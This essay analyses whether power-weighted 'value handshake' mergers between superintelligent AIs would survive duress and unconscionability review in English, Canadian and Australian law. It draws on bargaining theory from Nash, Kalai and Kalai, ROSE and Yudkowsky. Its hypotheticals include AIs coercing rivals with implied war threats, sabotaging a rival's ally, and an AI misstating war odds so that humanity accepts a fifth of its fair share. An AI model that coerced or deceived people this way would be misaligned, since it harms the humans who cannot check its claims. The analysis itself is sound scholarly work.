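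### Unavoidable war

Suppose instead that the two AIs inherit a war between automated weapons built by their makers. Neither can stop the fighting alone, but a successor controlling both arsenals could. The strong AI proposes a 90-10 merger and makes no threats. The weak AI cannot plead duress, because the danger does not come from a threat by the strong AI, just as Leffmann's danger did not come from the buyers of his Picasso.

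The three countries treat unconscionability differently. In *Heller*, the majority of the Supreme Court of Canada gave rescue at sea as the classic example of necessity, and said that a judge can find unequal bargaining power in such a case without finding duress. A judge who found such inequality in the merger would then ask whether the strong AI had gained too much by taking 0.27 of the 0.30 that the merger saves. There is no market price for comparison, but the strong AI would find it hard to explain what it did to earn 90% of a saving that neither party could achieve alone.

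The comparison with a rescue is imperfect because both AIs need the merger. A tug can sail away unharmed, but without a merger the strong AI would go on fighting, with an expected payoff of only 0.63. Still, the weak AI needs the deal more, because without it the weak AI has a 90% chance of being destroyed, compared with 10% for the strong AI.

An English court would probably hold the weak AI to its promise, because it would set the promise aside only if the strong AI had exploited the other's weakness in a morally reprehensible way. An AI that states the odds honestly and asks for a share equal to them has hardly done that. The weak AI's best precedent is *The Port Caledonia and The Anna*, in which the court cut the price of a rescue at sea, but the UK Supreme Court noted in *Times Travel* that the rules on salvage may apply only in maritime law.

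The result is less certain under Australian law. The strong AI knows how weak its rival is, so the outcome depends on whether this kind of weakness counts as a special disadvantage.

The High Court of Australia's decision in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v CG Berbatis Holdings Pty Ltd* (2003) suggests that a power-weighted merger would not be unconscionable merely because one party had more bargaining power. Mr and Mrs Roberts ran a fish and chip shop in a Western Australian shopping centre. Their lease was about to expire, and they had no right to renew it. A buyer had offered $65,500 for the business if he could get a satisfactory lease. The landlords would grant one only if the couple dropped their claims about past charges. Mrs Roberts thought they had overpaid by about $50,000, although the claims turned out to be worth less than $3,000. The couple took legal advice,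 decided they had no choice, and gave up the claims.

Chief Justice Gleeson held that the landlords had not acted unconscionably, because the couple could judge their own interests and suffered only from "a lack of ability to get their own way". Justice Kirby dissented. According to the ACCC, the consumer regulator that brought the case, he thought that "gross inequality of bargaining power" sharpened the issues of conscience.

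The weak AI is as good a judge of its interests as the Robertses were, but it has far more to lose. It could rely on an older formula, quoted by Gleeson, that covers parties whose need or other circumstances affect their ability "to conserve [their] own interests". An AI facing probable destruction can be able to judge its interests but unable to conserve them. However, Gleeson distinguished that inability from merely being in a worse bargaining position, and put most of his emphasis on the ability to judge.

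*Thorne v Kennedy* is more helpful to the weak AI because the fiancée understood the terms and the court still released her from them. If she had refused to sign, she would have lost her home, her community and her right to stay in Australia. But the High Court of Australia relied on a finding that she was too powerless to make "clear, calm or rational decisions". An AI that compares 0.10 with 0.07 and takes the larger number is making such a decision, so a judge would probably follow *Berbatis* and enforce the merger.

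### Removed alternatives

Suppose the weak AI once had an ally and a 30% chance of winning the war. The strong AI removes the ally, which cuts that chance to 10%, and then proposes a merger. As before, the fighting will continue unless they agree. A power-weighted merger would have given the weak AI 0.30 before it lost its ally and now gives it 0.10.

In England, the outcome depends on how the strong AI removed the ally. If it used sabotage, the weak AI had a legal claim against it, and the merger would extinguish that claim along with everything else the weak AI had. The weak AI could rely on *Borrelli v Ting* and *The Cenk K*. In *The Cenk K*, the judge held that a past unlawful act can amount to illegitimate pressure, as can a threat of a future one. But both cases concerned the settlement of an existing dispute, whereas the sabotage claim is a small part of what the weak AI surrenders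 in a merger. The UK Supreme Court left the boundaries of the doctrine open and told judges to extend it cautiously.

If the strong AI only offered the ally better terms, it acted like the airline in *Times Travel*, which used rights it already had. An English court would then give the weak AI no relief, however exposed it had become.

In Canada, the weak AI's unconscionability claim is at least as good as it would be in an unavoidable war, because courts there do not require proof that the stronger party did anything wrong. In Australia, the claim is somewhat better than in such a war. The court in *Thorne v Kennedy* counted it against the fiancé that he had partly created the disadvantage he exploited, and the strong AI has done the same. But the weak AI must still show a special disadvantage, and losing an ally does not impair its judgment. Zimmerman would have less difficulty with this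 case, because the strong AI resembles the kidnapper in his example.

The power-weighted rule makes sabotage unusually profitable. Cutting the weak AI's chance of victory by 20 percentage points moves 0.20 of the total to the strong AI. If the parties instead divided the gain from avoiding war equally, the same sabotage would cut the weak AI's share from 0.36 to 0.22, earning the strong AI only 0.14.

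### Silent calculation

In Alexander's version of the merger, reproduced on LessWrong, nobody threatens anyone. Defenders of power-weighted mergers argue that power affects the terms without anyone using it. If one AI has a button that can destroy half of what the other values, the other will concede more, even if nobody presses the button or mentions it.

This describes bargaining in general fairly well, but it does not fit the power-weighted rule exactly. Suppose that if the weak AI lost a war, its button would destroy half of whatever survived. The strong AI could then expect only 0.315 from fighting instead of 0.63, while the weak AI could still expect 0.07. Dividing the gain from merging equally would give the weak AI about 0.38. A merger based on the chance of victory would still give it 0.10, because the button reduces what the strong AI would win without changing who would win.

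It remains to decide whether an unspoken threat is a threat. One clue is that the weak AI accepts half of what it would have in peace. Let *q* be the chance of war if it refuses. Refusing is then worth

0.07*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*) = 0.20 − 0.13*q*,

which is less than 0.10 only if *q* is above about 77%. The odds of victory are therefore not enough to explain the agreement. The weak AI must also think that a refusal will very probably lead to war.

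If the strong AI would attack the weak one for refusing to merge, and expects the weak one to know this, the merger rests on an implied threat. Courts have not required such threats to be explicit. In *Williams v Bayley*, the bank's representatives told the father that they could not agree to suppress a serious crime and that a conviction would mean transportation for life. Although both remarks were statements of fact about the law, Lord Hodge described them as an implicit threat to prosecute the son. The High Court of Australia also includes implicit threats to end an engagement among the factors relevant to prenuptial agreements.

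A defender of the merger could reply that the strong AI, unlike the bank's representatives, has said nothing about attacking. The reply has some force, because owning weapons is not the same as threatening to use them. But the strong AI's proposal gives the weak AI a share equal to its chance of surviving an attack. Between parties that can predict each other, this conveys the alternative as clearly as the bank's hint did. If the strong AI did not intend to attack, it could say so, and the weak AI would refuse the proposal.

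If war would follow for reasons that neither AI controls, the war is unavoidable and their calculation is only a forecast. The hardest case is when each would attack because it feared that the other was about to. A judge could not easily say which had made the threat, and would probably have to set duress aside and examine the merger's terms.

### An unchecked forecast

The versions so far assume that the parties agree on the odds. Suppose now that the weak party is humanity, which would hand its resources to the successor but would not be replaced by it. The strong AI says that humans have a 2% chance of winning a war, when the true figure is 10%. Humans cannot check this, and they accept a share of 0.02, although they could have expected 0.07 from fighting. The merger always beats war for the weak party when the forecast is accurate, but here it leaves humans much worse off than war would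 have.

If the AI lied, the agreement is voidable for misrepresentation, so the humans need neither duress nor unconscionability. Unconscionability matters if the AI made an honest mistake or nobody can prove that it lied.

Canadian law treats this as the second common kind of inequality, in which only one party can understand what the terms mean. The humans expected a share that matched their real chances, and the contract gives them a fifth of that. If the forecast had been correct, they could not claim unfair surprise, but they could still argue that they agreed out of necessity.

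Under Australian law, the humans are in much the same position as the Amadios, who did not know how much trouble their son's company was in. The humans cannot judge whether the merger is in their interests, and the AI knows this, so it would have to show that the terms were fair. English courts also sometimes shift this burden. In *Fry v Lane* (1888), the judge said that a buyer who pays a poor and ignorant seller far too little must prove that the purchase was fair if the seller had no independent advice. But modern English law also requires culpable exploitation, so an AI that hurried the humans into signing would be in a weaker position than one that gave them time and access to its evidence.

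Independent advice would help only if the adviser could check the forecast. The AI might object that revealing a secret weapon would make it useless. One proposed solution is for the parties to agree on a checking procedure, with the humans promising in advance to accept a smaller share if the evidence is good. However, the AI reveals something just by admitting it has a secret, and humans may not understand the procedure any better than the forecast. It is reasonable for the AI to bear the burden of proof, since only the AI can supply the evidence. If it cannot prove its claim without losing its advantage, the humans should not have to accept the claim on trust.

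### How the merger divides the gain

The example gives the weak party 0.03 of a gain of 0.30. This follows from a general property of power-weighted mergers. Let *p* be the weak party's chance of winning, and let *c* be the fraction of the total that war destroys. In a war, the weak party can expect

*p*(1 − *c*),

and the two parties together can expect 1 − *c*. The merger gives the weak party *p* out of a total of 1. The total gain over war is therefore *c*, and the weak party's part of it is

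*p* − *p*(1 − *c*) = *pc*.

Dividing *pc* by *c* gives *p*, so the weak party's share of the gain equals its chance of winning, however costly war is. The table shows this for a party with a 10% chance.

| Fraction destroyed by war | Total gain from merging | Weak party in war | Weak party after the merger | Weak party's gain | Weak party if the gain is divided equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
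| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.46 |

In the last row, war would destroy almost everything, so victory is worth little, yet the merger still divides peacetime resources according to who would have won. The difference between the merger and an equal division is *c*(½ − *p*), so it grows as war becomes more destructive.

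The rule gives each party the same percentage gain over what it could expect from war. In the example, both get about 43% more, as 0.63 rises to 0.90 and 0.07 to 0.10. A defender could say that this treats the parties alike, but equal percentages only preserve the ratio that the parties started with. They divide the gain fairly if that ratio was fair, and here it reflects only who would win a fight.

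The result also limits which mergers unconscionability could invalidate. A rule requiring each party to get at least 20% of the gain would invalidate exactly those mergers in which the weaker party had less than a 20% chance of winning. In Alexander's own example, the weaker AI has a 40% chance, so it gets 40% of the gain. If war would destroy 0.30 of the total value, the weaker AI gets 0.40 from the merger and would get 0.43 if the gain were divided equally. Few judges would call that grossly unfair. Unfair terms are a serious complaint only when power is very unequal, but a party can object to a threat at any odds.

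### Separating the two complaints

The weak AI can complain that the strong one used a threat to make war, rather than peace, the fallback if they don't merge. This is mainly a claim of duress. The weak AI can also complain that the strong one took too much of the gain from merging, whatever the fallback, which is mainly a claim of unconscionability. The figures below show what the weak AI would get under each combination of fallback and division.

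| Fallback | Gain divided equally | Gain divided by chance of victory |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| War | 0.22 | 0.10 |

Under the power-weighted merger, the weak AI gets 0.15 less than it would under an equal division starting from peace. How much of this loss comes from the threat depends on whether the fallback or the division is changed first. Changing the fallback first reduces 0.25 to 0.22, so the threat accounts for 0.03, a fifth of the loss, and the division accounts for the other 0.12. Changing the division first reduces 0.25 to 0.21, a loss of 0.04, and changing the fallback then reduces 0.21 to 0.10, so the threat accounts for 0.11, almost three quarters of the loss.

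The order matters because the effect of a lower fallback depends on how the parties divide the gain. Moving from peace to war lowers the weak AI's fallback by 0.13 and increases the gain from agreement by 0.20. If the parties share the gain equally, the weak AI recovers 0.10 of the 0.13 it lost, but if it gets only a tenth of the gain, it recovers 0.02. Averaging the two orders would attribute 0.07 to the threat and 0.08 to the division, but no legal rule requires an average. A judge who compared the merger directly with 0.25 would not need to apportion the loss, though one who could correct only the threat or only the division would have to decide how much that correction would restore.

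Duress and unconscionability can also arise separately. If a strong AI threatens war to impose a 78-22 merger, it has committed duress even though the merger splits the gain relative to war equally. A strong AI that proposes 90-10 during an unavoidable war has made no threat, so the weak AI can complain only about the division.

A fairer division alone may not help the weak party much when the strong party would lose little by fighting. Suppose humanity had a 1% chance of winning a war against an AI, and the war would destroy only 2% of the total. A merger would give humans 1% of the total, and an equal division of the gain from avoiding war would give them 1.98%. The most the AI would concede before it preferred to fight is 2.98%. Humans would then need a right to peace far more than a fairer split.

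### The case for invalidity and four objections

An argument against enforcing the merger could combine both complaints:

1. The weak party could not refuse without risking destruction.
2. The merger gives it less than an equal division of the gain would, whether the fallback is peace or war.
3. The only reason for the difference is the strong party's greater ability to win a war.
4. The ability to win a war does not entitle anyone to a larger share.
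5. If a party could not reasonably refuse an agreement, it is not bound by terms that rest on an advantage of this kind.
6. Therefore, the weak party is not bound by the 90-10 division.

The first premise is true when the strong party threatens war, when war is unavoidable, and when both parties expect war after a refusal. The second is arithmetic, but it matters only if equal division is a suitable standard. That is doubtful when one party needs the deal much more than the other. The third follows from the derivation, because two parties with equal chances would get half each.

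The fourth premise is a moral claim. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka 2025) quotes the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that a fair agreement between free and equal persons must exclude bargaining advantages that have accumulated over time. Rawls rejected distribution according to "threat advantage" for the same reason. This supports the premise only indirectly, because he was discussing the basic arrangements of a society whose members cooperate, not a single deal between enemies. Someone who thinks that morality consists of rules that benefit everyone may answer that such rules must reflect bargaining power, or the powerful will have no reason to accept them. That explains why a strong AI would want a 90-10 merger, but it gives no one else a reason to help enforce it.

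The three legal systems disagree on the fifth premise. The Canadian majority accepts something close to it, whereas English and Australian judges usually require more than necessity and a one-sided gain.

One objection is that the weak party gains from the merger. But it gains only compared with war. If the strong AI is threatening that war, the comparison assumes that it is entitled to make war the alternative. If war would otherwise be unavoidable, the gain is real, but as with the *Richmond*'s oil, this does not prove that the gain was divided fairly.

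The objection that superintelligent parties are not ignorant is harder to answer. They need no protection from small print, and neither could claim to have misunderstood the terms. This probably defeats the Australian claim in an unavoidable war, as *Berbatis* shows. It does not affect a Canadian claim based on necessity, or a claim of duress, since a victim of duress can understand the threat perfectly. It also does not apply to humans who cannot check an AI's forecast.

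Settling a lawsuit according to the odds of winning is easier to justify than merging according to the odds of winning a war. Defenders of the merger might also say that the odds are facts rather than threats, as they are in the many lawsuits settled on this basis. A claimant with a 60% chance of winning $100,000 may accept about $60,000, and nobody calls that duress. But a claimant may lawfully sue in good faith, and the chance of winning in court is at least rough evidence of what the claimant is legally owed, while the chance of winning a war is not evidence of either party's rights. The odds of winning a war also affect the weak AI's decision only if war is likely after a refusal. Where that likelihood depends on what the strong AI would choose to do, the odds measure how effective its threat is.

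The last objection is that invalidating the agreement would return the weak party to war. Chief Justice Gleeson of the High Court of Australia made a similar point in *Berbatis*. He reasoned that if the landlords broke the law by attaching a condition to a new lease, which they were free to refuse, their lawyers should have told them not to discuss a new lease at all. That would have cost the Robertses far more than their claims were worth. The couple never asked a court to cancel the deal, and Gleeson said cancellation was the last thing they wanted.

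When the strong AI has threatened war, the objection depends on whether it would carry out the threat. With the original figures, it would be worse off if it attacked. If war would destroy only 0.10, it would attack, and the weak AI would get 0.09 instead of 0.10. A judge who released the weak AI from its promise but could not protect it would then leave it worse off.

When war is unavoidable without a merger, simply cancelling the merger would leave the weak AI 0.03 worse off and the strong one 0.27 worse off. That is a good reason not to void such mergers, but it does little to justify enforcing them at 90-10. If the strong AI knew that a judge would enforce a 78-22 division and nothing more favourable to it, it would still have a reason to merge, because it expects only 0.63 from fighting.

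## What an unconscionability standard for value handshakes would need

Nobody has written the standard a judge would need to enforce a merger at 78-22 instead of 90-10. It would have to specify each party's fallback, which parties need protection, and which terms are too unfair to stand. It would also have to specify when the review takes place, who carries it out, and what happens to a merger that fails it. Courts take most of this from existing law, but two AIs with no common legal system would have to agree on all of it in advance.

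### A fallback that threats cannot move

If the parties divide the gain from agreement, measured from their fallbacks, each can improve its share by making the other's fallback worse. Nash's 1950 solution took the fallbacks as given. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended it to situations in which threats matter. Each party first commits to what it will do if the talks fail, choosing that threat for its effect on the later division. The two then divide the gain by the 1950 rule.

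Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, show that the answer is simple when the parties can make side payments and their utility rises in line with the money. All the main solutions then coincide. If the largest possible total is *T* and the fallbacks are *d*₁ and *d*₂, the first party gets

(*T* + *d*₁ − *d*₂) / 2.

In the worked example, the total is 1. The strong AI gets (1 + 0.70 − 0.20)/2 = 0.75 if the fallback is peace and (1 + 0.63 − 0.07)/2 = 0.78 if it is war. Only the difference between the two sides' fallback values matters, so a side gains from a threat whenever carrying it out would hurt the other side more. War would leave the weak AI 0.13 worse off than peace and the strong AI 0.07 worse off, so threatening war gains the strong AI half the difference, 0.03.

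Kalai and Kalai illustrate the rule with two hot-dog vendors, who can each set up at a beach with 200 customers or an airport with 80. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second $1, and they split the customers equally if they choose the same place. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. If the first took the beach and the second the airport, they would earn $680 together. The formula gives the first vendor $440 and the second $240, so the first pays the second $160 to stay away from the beach. The second vendor can bargain for this payment because it could otherwise take half the beach's customers.

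One of the axioms behind this result is that an additional strategy never reduces a player's payoff. That is sensible for vendors, because an arbiter should not penalise people for revealing their options. For AIs, it means that a new weapon never hurts its owner in negotiations and often helps. Even the weak AI could raise its share from 0.25 to about 0.38 by threatening war if it had the button from the previous section, which would destroy half of what survived if the weak AI lost. A standard based on this rule would encourage both sides to build more destructive weapons.

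One alternative is to treat a threat as a limit on the agreement rather than its starting point. Ray and Vohra (2024) develop a rule of this kind for groups in which some members can threaten to break away. The agreement must respect what the threatening coalition could get, but the rule does not subtract that amount when measuring gains, as it would subtract a fallback. By analogy, a merger would have to give the strong AI at least the 0.63 it expects from war, but the parties would measure their gains from peace. A 75-25 division meets that condition, so the threat changes nothing. But if war would destroy only 0.10 of the total, the strong AI needs at least 0.81 and the weak one needs 0.20 to match peace. These add up to 1.01, so no agreement can satisfy both.

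#### The ROSE value

A writer on LessWrong proposed another way to resist threats in 2022. The name ROSE stands for "random-order surplus extraction", and for two parties it works as follows:

1. One party moves first and assumes that the other will reply with whatever is best for itself.
2. The first party works out what that reply would be worth to the other. It pays the other just enough to match this amount in return for acting to maximise the total, and keeps the rest.
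3. The parties repeat the calculation with the other one moving first.
4. Each party's ROSE value is the average of its two results.

Suppose the merger goes ahead only if both AIs join. When the strong AI moves first, the weak one could refuse and keep 0.20, so the strong AI gives it 0.20 and keeps 0.80. When the weak AI moves first, the strong one could refuse and keep 0.70, so the weak AI gets 0.30. Averaged over the two cases, the strong AI gets 0.75 and the weak AI gets 0.25, the same as they would get by splitting the gain from peace equally.

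Suppose the strong AI has a device that can destroy 0.10 of the weak AI's payoff, at no cost to itself, whatever the weak AI does. Under Nash's rule, the weak AI's fallback drops to 0.10 and the strong AI's share rises from 0.75 to 0.80. Under ROSE, the device doesn't help the strong AI. If the strong AI moves first and uses it, refusing is worth 0.10 less to the weak AI, so the weak AI will accept 0.10 less. But the total to be divided also falls by 0.10, so the strong AI still keeps 0.80. If the weak AI moves first, the strong AI's best reply is still worth 0.70.

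The two effects cancel only because the device does the same harm whether the weak AI cooperates or not. A threat to attack unless the weak AI merges is different, because it destroys nothing if the weak AI gives in. If the strong AI can commit to this threat when it moves first, refusing is worth only 0.07 to the weak AI, and the strong AI keeps 0.93. If the weak AI can also start a war, it can limit the strong AI to 0.63 and keep 0.37. The averages are then 0.78 for the strong AI and 0.22 for the weak AI, the same as Nash's rule gives when the fallback is war.

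ROSE's inventor recognised that a party can still gain by making conditional threats. The threat behind a value handshake is conditional, so ROSE alone would not protect the weak AI from it. ROSE also has a drawback when one side can act and the other can only pay. A baker who has already baked a loaf, and would otherwise throw it away, gets about a cent for it even if the ingredients cost a dollar. He can avoid this by agreeing on a price before he bakes, so the method suits bargains that the parties settle before either has invested in them.

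A simpler solution is to write the fallback into the standard. A reviewer would ignore any harm that one party would do only because the other refused. In the original example, the fallback would then be peace, because the strong AI would gain nothing from attacking except to support its demand. This does not help when the strong AI would profit from conquest, since it would then attack without making any demand. To cover that case, the standard would also have to treat the weak AI as entitled to peace. That is a moral or legal choice, and it means the fallback in the standard no longer predicts what will happen if the parties fail to agree.

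### A test of weakness

Contract law mostly protects people who misunderstood a document, trusted the wrong adviser or had no way to refuse. An AI that can read every line of the successor's code probably couldn't claim that it lacked the education to understand the agreement. But it may still lack the forecast of who would win a conflict, the means to check that forecast, or enough independence to survive refusing.

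In a power-weighted merger, the forecast of who would win a conflict determines each side's share. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Andrew Critch notes that a party may exaggerate its best alternative to an agreement so that the other will concede it a higher priority. The power-weighted rule rewards exaggerating the odds as much as it rewards sabotage, since each extra percentage point gains a party another 1% of everything. If the fallback is peace, the odds of victory don't affect the terms, although the strong AI could still exaggerate what it has in peace.

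Critch also suggests that a party might give up some control over a shared machine in return for information. Between equals this is ordinary trade. But if a weak party has to give up control to see the strong party's forecast, it is trading for the evidence it needs to decide whether the strong party is cheating it. A standard should therefore require the strong party to disclose its forecast without asking for anything in return, or accept that the weak party could not judge the deal.

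Verification can benefit the strong party too. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky 2022) models a dispute in which one player claims resources and the other, who sees the claim only imperfectly, accepts or contests it. Conflict sometimes breaks out even though each player knows exactly what the other wants, and the risk is greater when the second player sees the claim less clearly. When both players make claims, each is better off if the other can observe her claim more precisely. The model concerns claims, not military forecasts, so it supports only an analogy, but it suggests that a strong AI should want its rival to be able to check what the AI is asking for.

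A party can have all the evidence and still be unable to refuse. An AI that runs on its rival's servers or buys electricity from it may survive only a few minutes after refusing. A reviewer should look at what the weak party would still control if the talks failed. This test is closer to Canadian law, which focuses on whether a party can protect its interests, than to Australian law, which gives more weight to whether it can judge them.

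A numerical threshold, such as a 20% chance of winning a war, would work better as a presumption than as a strict cutoff. Below it, the strong party would have to prove that the terms were fair, as the bank had to in *Amadio*. A strict cutoff would be easier to apply, but a party with a 21% chance needs nearly as much protection as one with 19%, and the strong party could avoid review by adjusting its forecast slightly.

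This test would send nearly all power-weighted mergers between unequal parties on to a review of their terms, because the weaker party always fears war. Courts resist tests this broad because they put millions of ordinary contracts in doubt. That concern matters little here because superintelligences would rarely merge. If each merger reduced their number, the last would be final, so reviewing all of them would take little effort compared with what is at stake.

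### A measure of unfair terms

The simplest measure is a floor at the peace outcome. A merger would fail if it gave the weak AI less than 0.20, which is what it would have if the two left each other alone. The reviewer only has to compare two outcomes for one party, without putting both parties' utilities on a common scale. But this floor lets the strong AI take the whole gain from merging, because a deal that gave the weak AI exactly 0.20 would pass.

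A floor at a quarter of the gain would guarantee the weak party some benefit. The floor is 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.225 if the gain is measured from peace, and 0.07 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.145 if it is measured from war.

| Floor | Least for the weak AI | Most for the strong AI | Power-weighted merger (0.10) | Equal division from war (0.22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace outcome | 0.20 | 0.80 | Fails | Passes |
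| A quarter of the gain from peace | 0.225 | 0.775 | Fails | Just fails |
| A quarter of the gain from war | 0.145 | 0.855 | Fails | Passes |

The merger fails all three, but the choice of fallback still matters. If a strong AI gets its rival's share measured from war instead of peace, the quarter-of-the-gain floor drops by 0.08, more than a third. But if war is unavoidable, neither party could have had peace, so only the war figure describes their real alternatives.

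A reviewer can also apply the quarter rule without a common scale. She would first find the best result the weak AI could get without leaving the strong AI below its fallback, which is 0.30 if the fallback is peace and 0.37 if it is war. She would then require the merger to take the weak AI at least a quarter of the way from its own fallback to that result. In this example, the method gives the same figures as a common scale but uses only the weak AI's own utilities.

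No argument shows that the right fraction is a quarter rather than a fifth or a third. A strong party would also tend to ask for the most the floor allows, as a tug's captain would if courts reduced his price only to the legal maximum. This is a good reason to use the floor only to identify bargains bad enough to need correction, and to use a different figure for the correction itself. A numerical floor is clearer than words like "grossly" and "unduly", so both parties can work out before they negotiate which demands will fail.

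The standard must also state its floor in outcomes rather than weights, because with linear utilities and a single resource, unequal weights give one party everything and equal weights leave the division open. Critch raises the same problem, noting that a policy that serves one player and ignores the other is Pareto-optimal. He suggests changing the players' utility functions very slightly so that each set of weights picks out a single result. This would make the utility functions a little less accurate, but a reviewer could then tell from the weights what each party would receive.

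### Review before the parties merge

In Alexander's version, the AIs agree on their successor before they rewrite themselves. The merger should be reviewed after the design is finished and while both AIs still exist, because the weak AI cannot cancel it afterwards.

In a gradual replacement, like the one in *AI 2027*, each transfer leaves the weak party with less to withhold, so its bargaining position worsens as the merger proceeds. A reviewer should therefore approve the terms before the first transfer and use later reviews only to check that both sides are keeping to them.

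The standard would have to examine more than the opening weights, because when the parties' beliefs differ, an efficient successor shifts weight towards the party whose beliefs predict better. Under Critch's main theorem, the successor must also use each party's own beliefs to predict how well an action will serve that party.

Suppose the robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob starts by giving them equal weight. It then sees that the cake is red, which Alice had thought 90% likely and Bob 10%. Their weights become 0.9 and 0.1. The robot splits the cake only when Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, so it gives her the whole cake.

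In advance, both preferred this arrangement to sharing. But whatever the colour, one gets a utility of 30 and the other gets nothing, while sharing would have given them 40 in total. They expected extra utility only because they disagreed, and at most one of them could be right.

A stronger AI may well be the better predictor. Suppose the opening weights are 60-40 in the strong AI's favor, and the strong AI assigned 80% probability to what the successor first observes, while the weak AI assigned it 20%. The weights become about 86-14, then 96-4 after a second observation like the first. A reviewer who had looked only at the opening weights would have approved a merger that soon gave the weak party almost no weight.

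She could prevent this by requiring fixed shares, but this would forbid bets that both sides want. Or she could allow the weights to shift but calculate the weak party's expected share from the best forecast available, not from that party's own beliefs. The second option leaves the parties more freedom, but it needs a forecaster both sides trust.

There is a case for either rule, even though both look paternalistic when two superintelligences presumably know how to bet. Critch's theorem assumes that the players know each other's beliefs and have already revised their own in response. A weak AI that knew its rival had better evidence would move its estimates towards the rival's, leaving less to bet on. If the two still disagree sharply and one has much more information, the weak party has probably not seen the information it needs.

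### Someone to apply the standard

Other powers could enforce the standard by refusing to deal with a successor whose merger had failed review, much as states can refuse to recognise a coerced treaty. They have some reason to, because a strong AI that absorbs one rival on harsh terms may turn to them next. But the successor will be stronger than either AI was before the merger, and third parties that might have opposed the strong AI alone may not dare to oppose the successor. The strong AI could also offer them part of its gain. Third parties are most useful before the merger, when they can still support the weak side.

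The parties could instead build the standard into the successor. They might instruct it to re-examine the forecast once it has both sides' information, and to change the shares if the forecast was false or one side had extorted the terms. The successor would have better evidence than any outside judge and enough power to carry out its decision. But the strong party has to accept the instruction, and a party that can dictate 90-10 terms can probably also dictate who reviews them.

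That leaves the weak party's own policy on what to refuse. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) considers two agents that can read each other's code and will play four rounds of a game. Each gets 12 if they always cooperate and 8 if they never do. One agent offers a deal that gives it 14 and the other 9. The other agent would get more by accepting than the 8 it would get without cooperation, but an agent known to accept such deals will be offered only such deals. Yudkowsky proposes accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have done under a fair one. A result of 10 for the agent and 11 for its opponent would be acceptable, because the opponent would have got 12 under the fair bargain.

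He later turned the idea into a rule about probabilities. Suppose two people will divide $10 if they agree and get nothing otherwise, and one demands $6 when $5 would be fair. The other should accept with a probability slightly below five sixths. The person demanding $6 then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so the demand does not pay, but the two still usually reach a deal.

The same calculation works for a merger if war will follow a refusal. Let *F* be the strong AI's fair share, *D* its demand, *d* what it expects from war, and *a* the probability that the weak AI accepts. The demand brings no profit if

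*aD* + (1 − *a*)*d* ≤ *F*, or *a* ≤ (*F* − *d*) / (*D* − *d*).

If the fair share is 0.78 and the demand is 0.90, *a* can be at most 0.15/0.27, or 55.6%. The weak AI's expected payoff is then 0.556 × 0.10 + 0.444 × 0.07, or about 0.087.

| Strong AI's demand | Highest acceptance rate | Strong AI expects | Weak AI expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 100% | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 0.80 | 88% | 0.78 | 0.185 |
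| 0.85 | 68% | 0.78 | 0.125 |
| 0.90 | 56% | 0.78 | 0.087 |

The weak AI only has to accept an excessive demand slightly less often than the table allows to make it a losing choice. Against a power-weighted demand, it doesn't need to know how destructive the war would be. If its chance of winning is *p* and it regards an equal division of the gain from avoiding war as fair, the highest acceptance rate is 1/(2(1 − *p*)), which doesn't depend on the fraction that war destroys. An AI with a 40% chance of winning could accept 83% of the time.

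This policy requires no court, but it has serious drawbacks. Against a demand of 0.90, it leads to war 44% of the time. Once the strong AI has made that demand, the weak one would do better to accept for certain, which would give it 0.10 rather than 0.087. The policy therefore works only if the weak AI has committed to it and the strong AI can verify the commitment before making a demand. If refusing would lead to peace, the weak AI should simply refuse, because it would keep 0.20.

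The policy is also weaker when the other side has other opportunities, which Yudkowsky notes an agent must take into account. A strong AI facing several weak ones might lose little when one refuses if another will accept. Wolitzky's model suggests that, when similar disputes recur, aggressive claims can be deterred if the claimant also sees the evidence the responder reacts to, but deterrence may be impossible if only the responder sees it. A strong AI that cannot tell whether a refusal was due to its demand or to chance has little reason to moderate the demand.

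### When the parties disagree about fairness

The calculation assumes that 78-22 is fair, but the strong AI may sincerely believe that 90-10 is. If the strong AI follows the same kind of policy, it will sometimes reject the weak AI's proposals too. An offer of 78-22 gives the weak AI 0.22, when the strong AI thinks it deserves 0.10. To make such an offer unprofitable, the strong AI must accept it no more than (0.10 − 0.07)/(0.22 − 0.07), or 20%, of the time. War then follows at least 80% of these offers, even though neither side is trying to exploit the other.

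*Cooperative Oracles*, a later post that formalizes Yudkowsky's idea, gives each player its own set of fair outcomes, so the players don't have to share a definition of fairness. But the further apart their definitions are, the more they waste. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post proposed letting each side's idea of fairness determine only what the other side gets. Each AI would then receive the share the other thinks it deserves, which is 0.78 for the strong AI and 0.10 for the weak one. They would lose 0.12 of the total, but both would do better than in war, and neither could increase its own payoff by changing its standard.

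Another commenter objected that this gives the parties no reason to be generous either. A party that loses nothing by assigning its rival a low payoff might do so out of spite, or to extract concessions elsewhere. Yudkowsky's version avoids this by slightly reducing the other side's payoff with each step away from fairness.

The danger grows when the parties bind themselves before either can check what the other has done. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between powerful AIs, gives an example in its 2026 research agenda in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, and discover too late that the other has done the same. Promising to give way if the demands conflict may not help, because a party known to give way invites higher demands. Each therefore has a reason to make its commitment unconditional.

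The Center's agenda is about safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the way parties bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. These changes leave the parties' demands alone and reduce the damage when bargaining fails, so they don't require agreement on what is fair. For example, an AI that cares about thumbtacks could adopt what the Center calls a surrogate goal, by committing to treat threats against some worthless object exactly like threats against thumbtacks. If the object is easier for the other side to threaten, it will threaten the object instead, and if the talks fail it will destroy something that nobody values.

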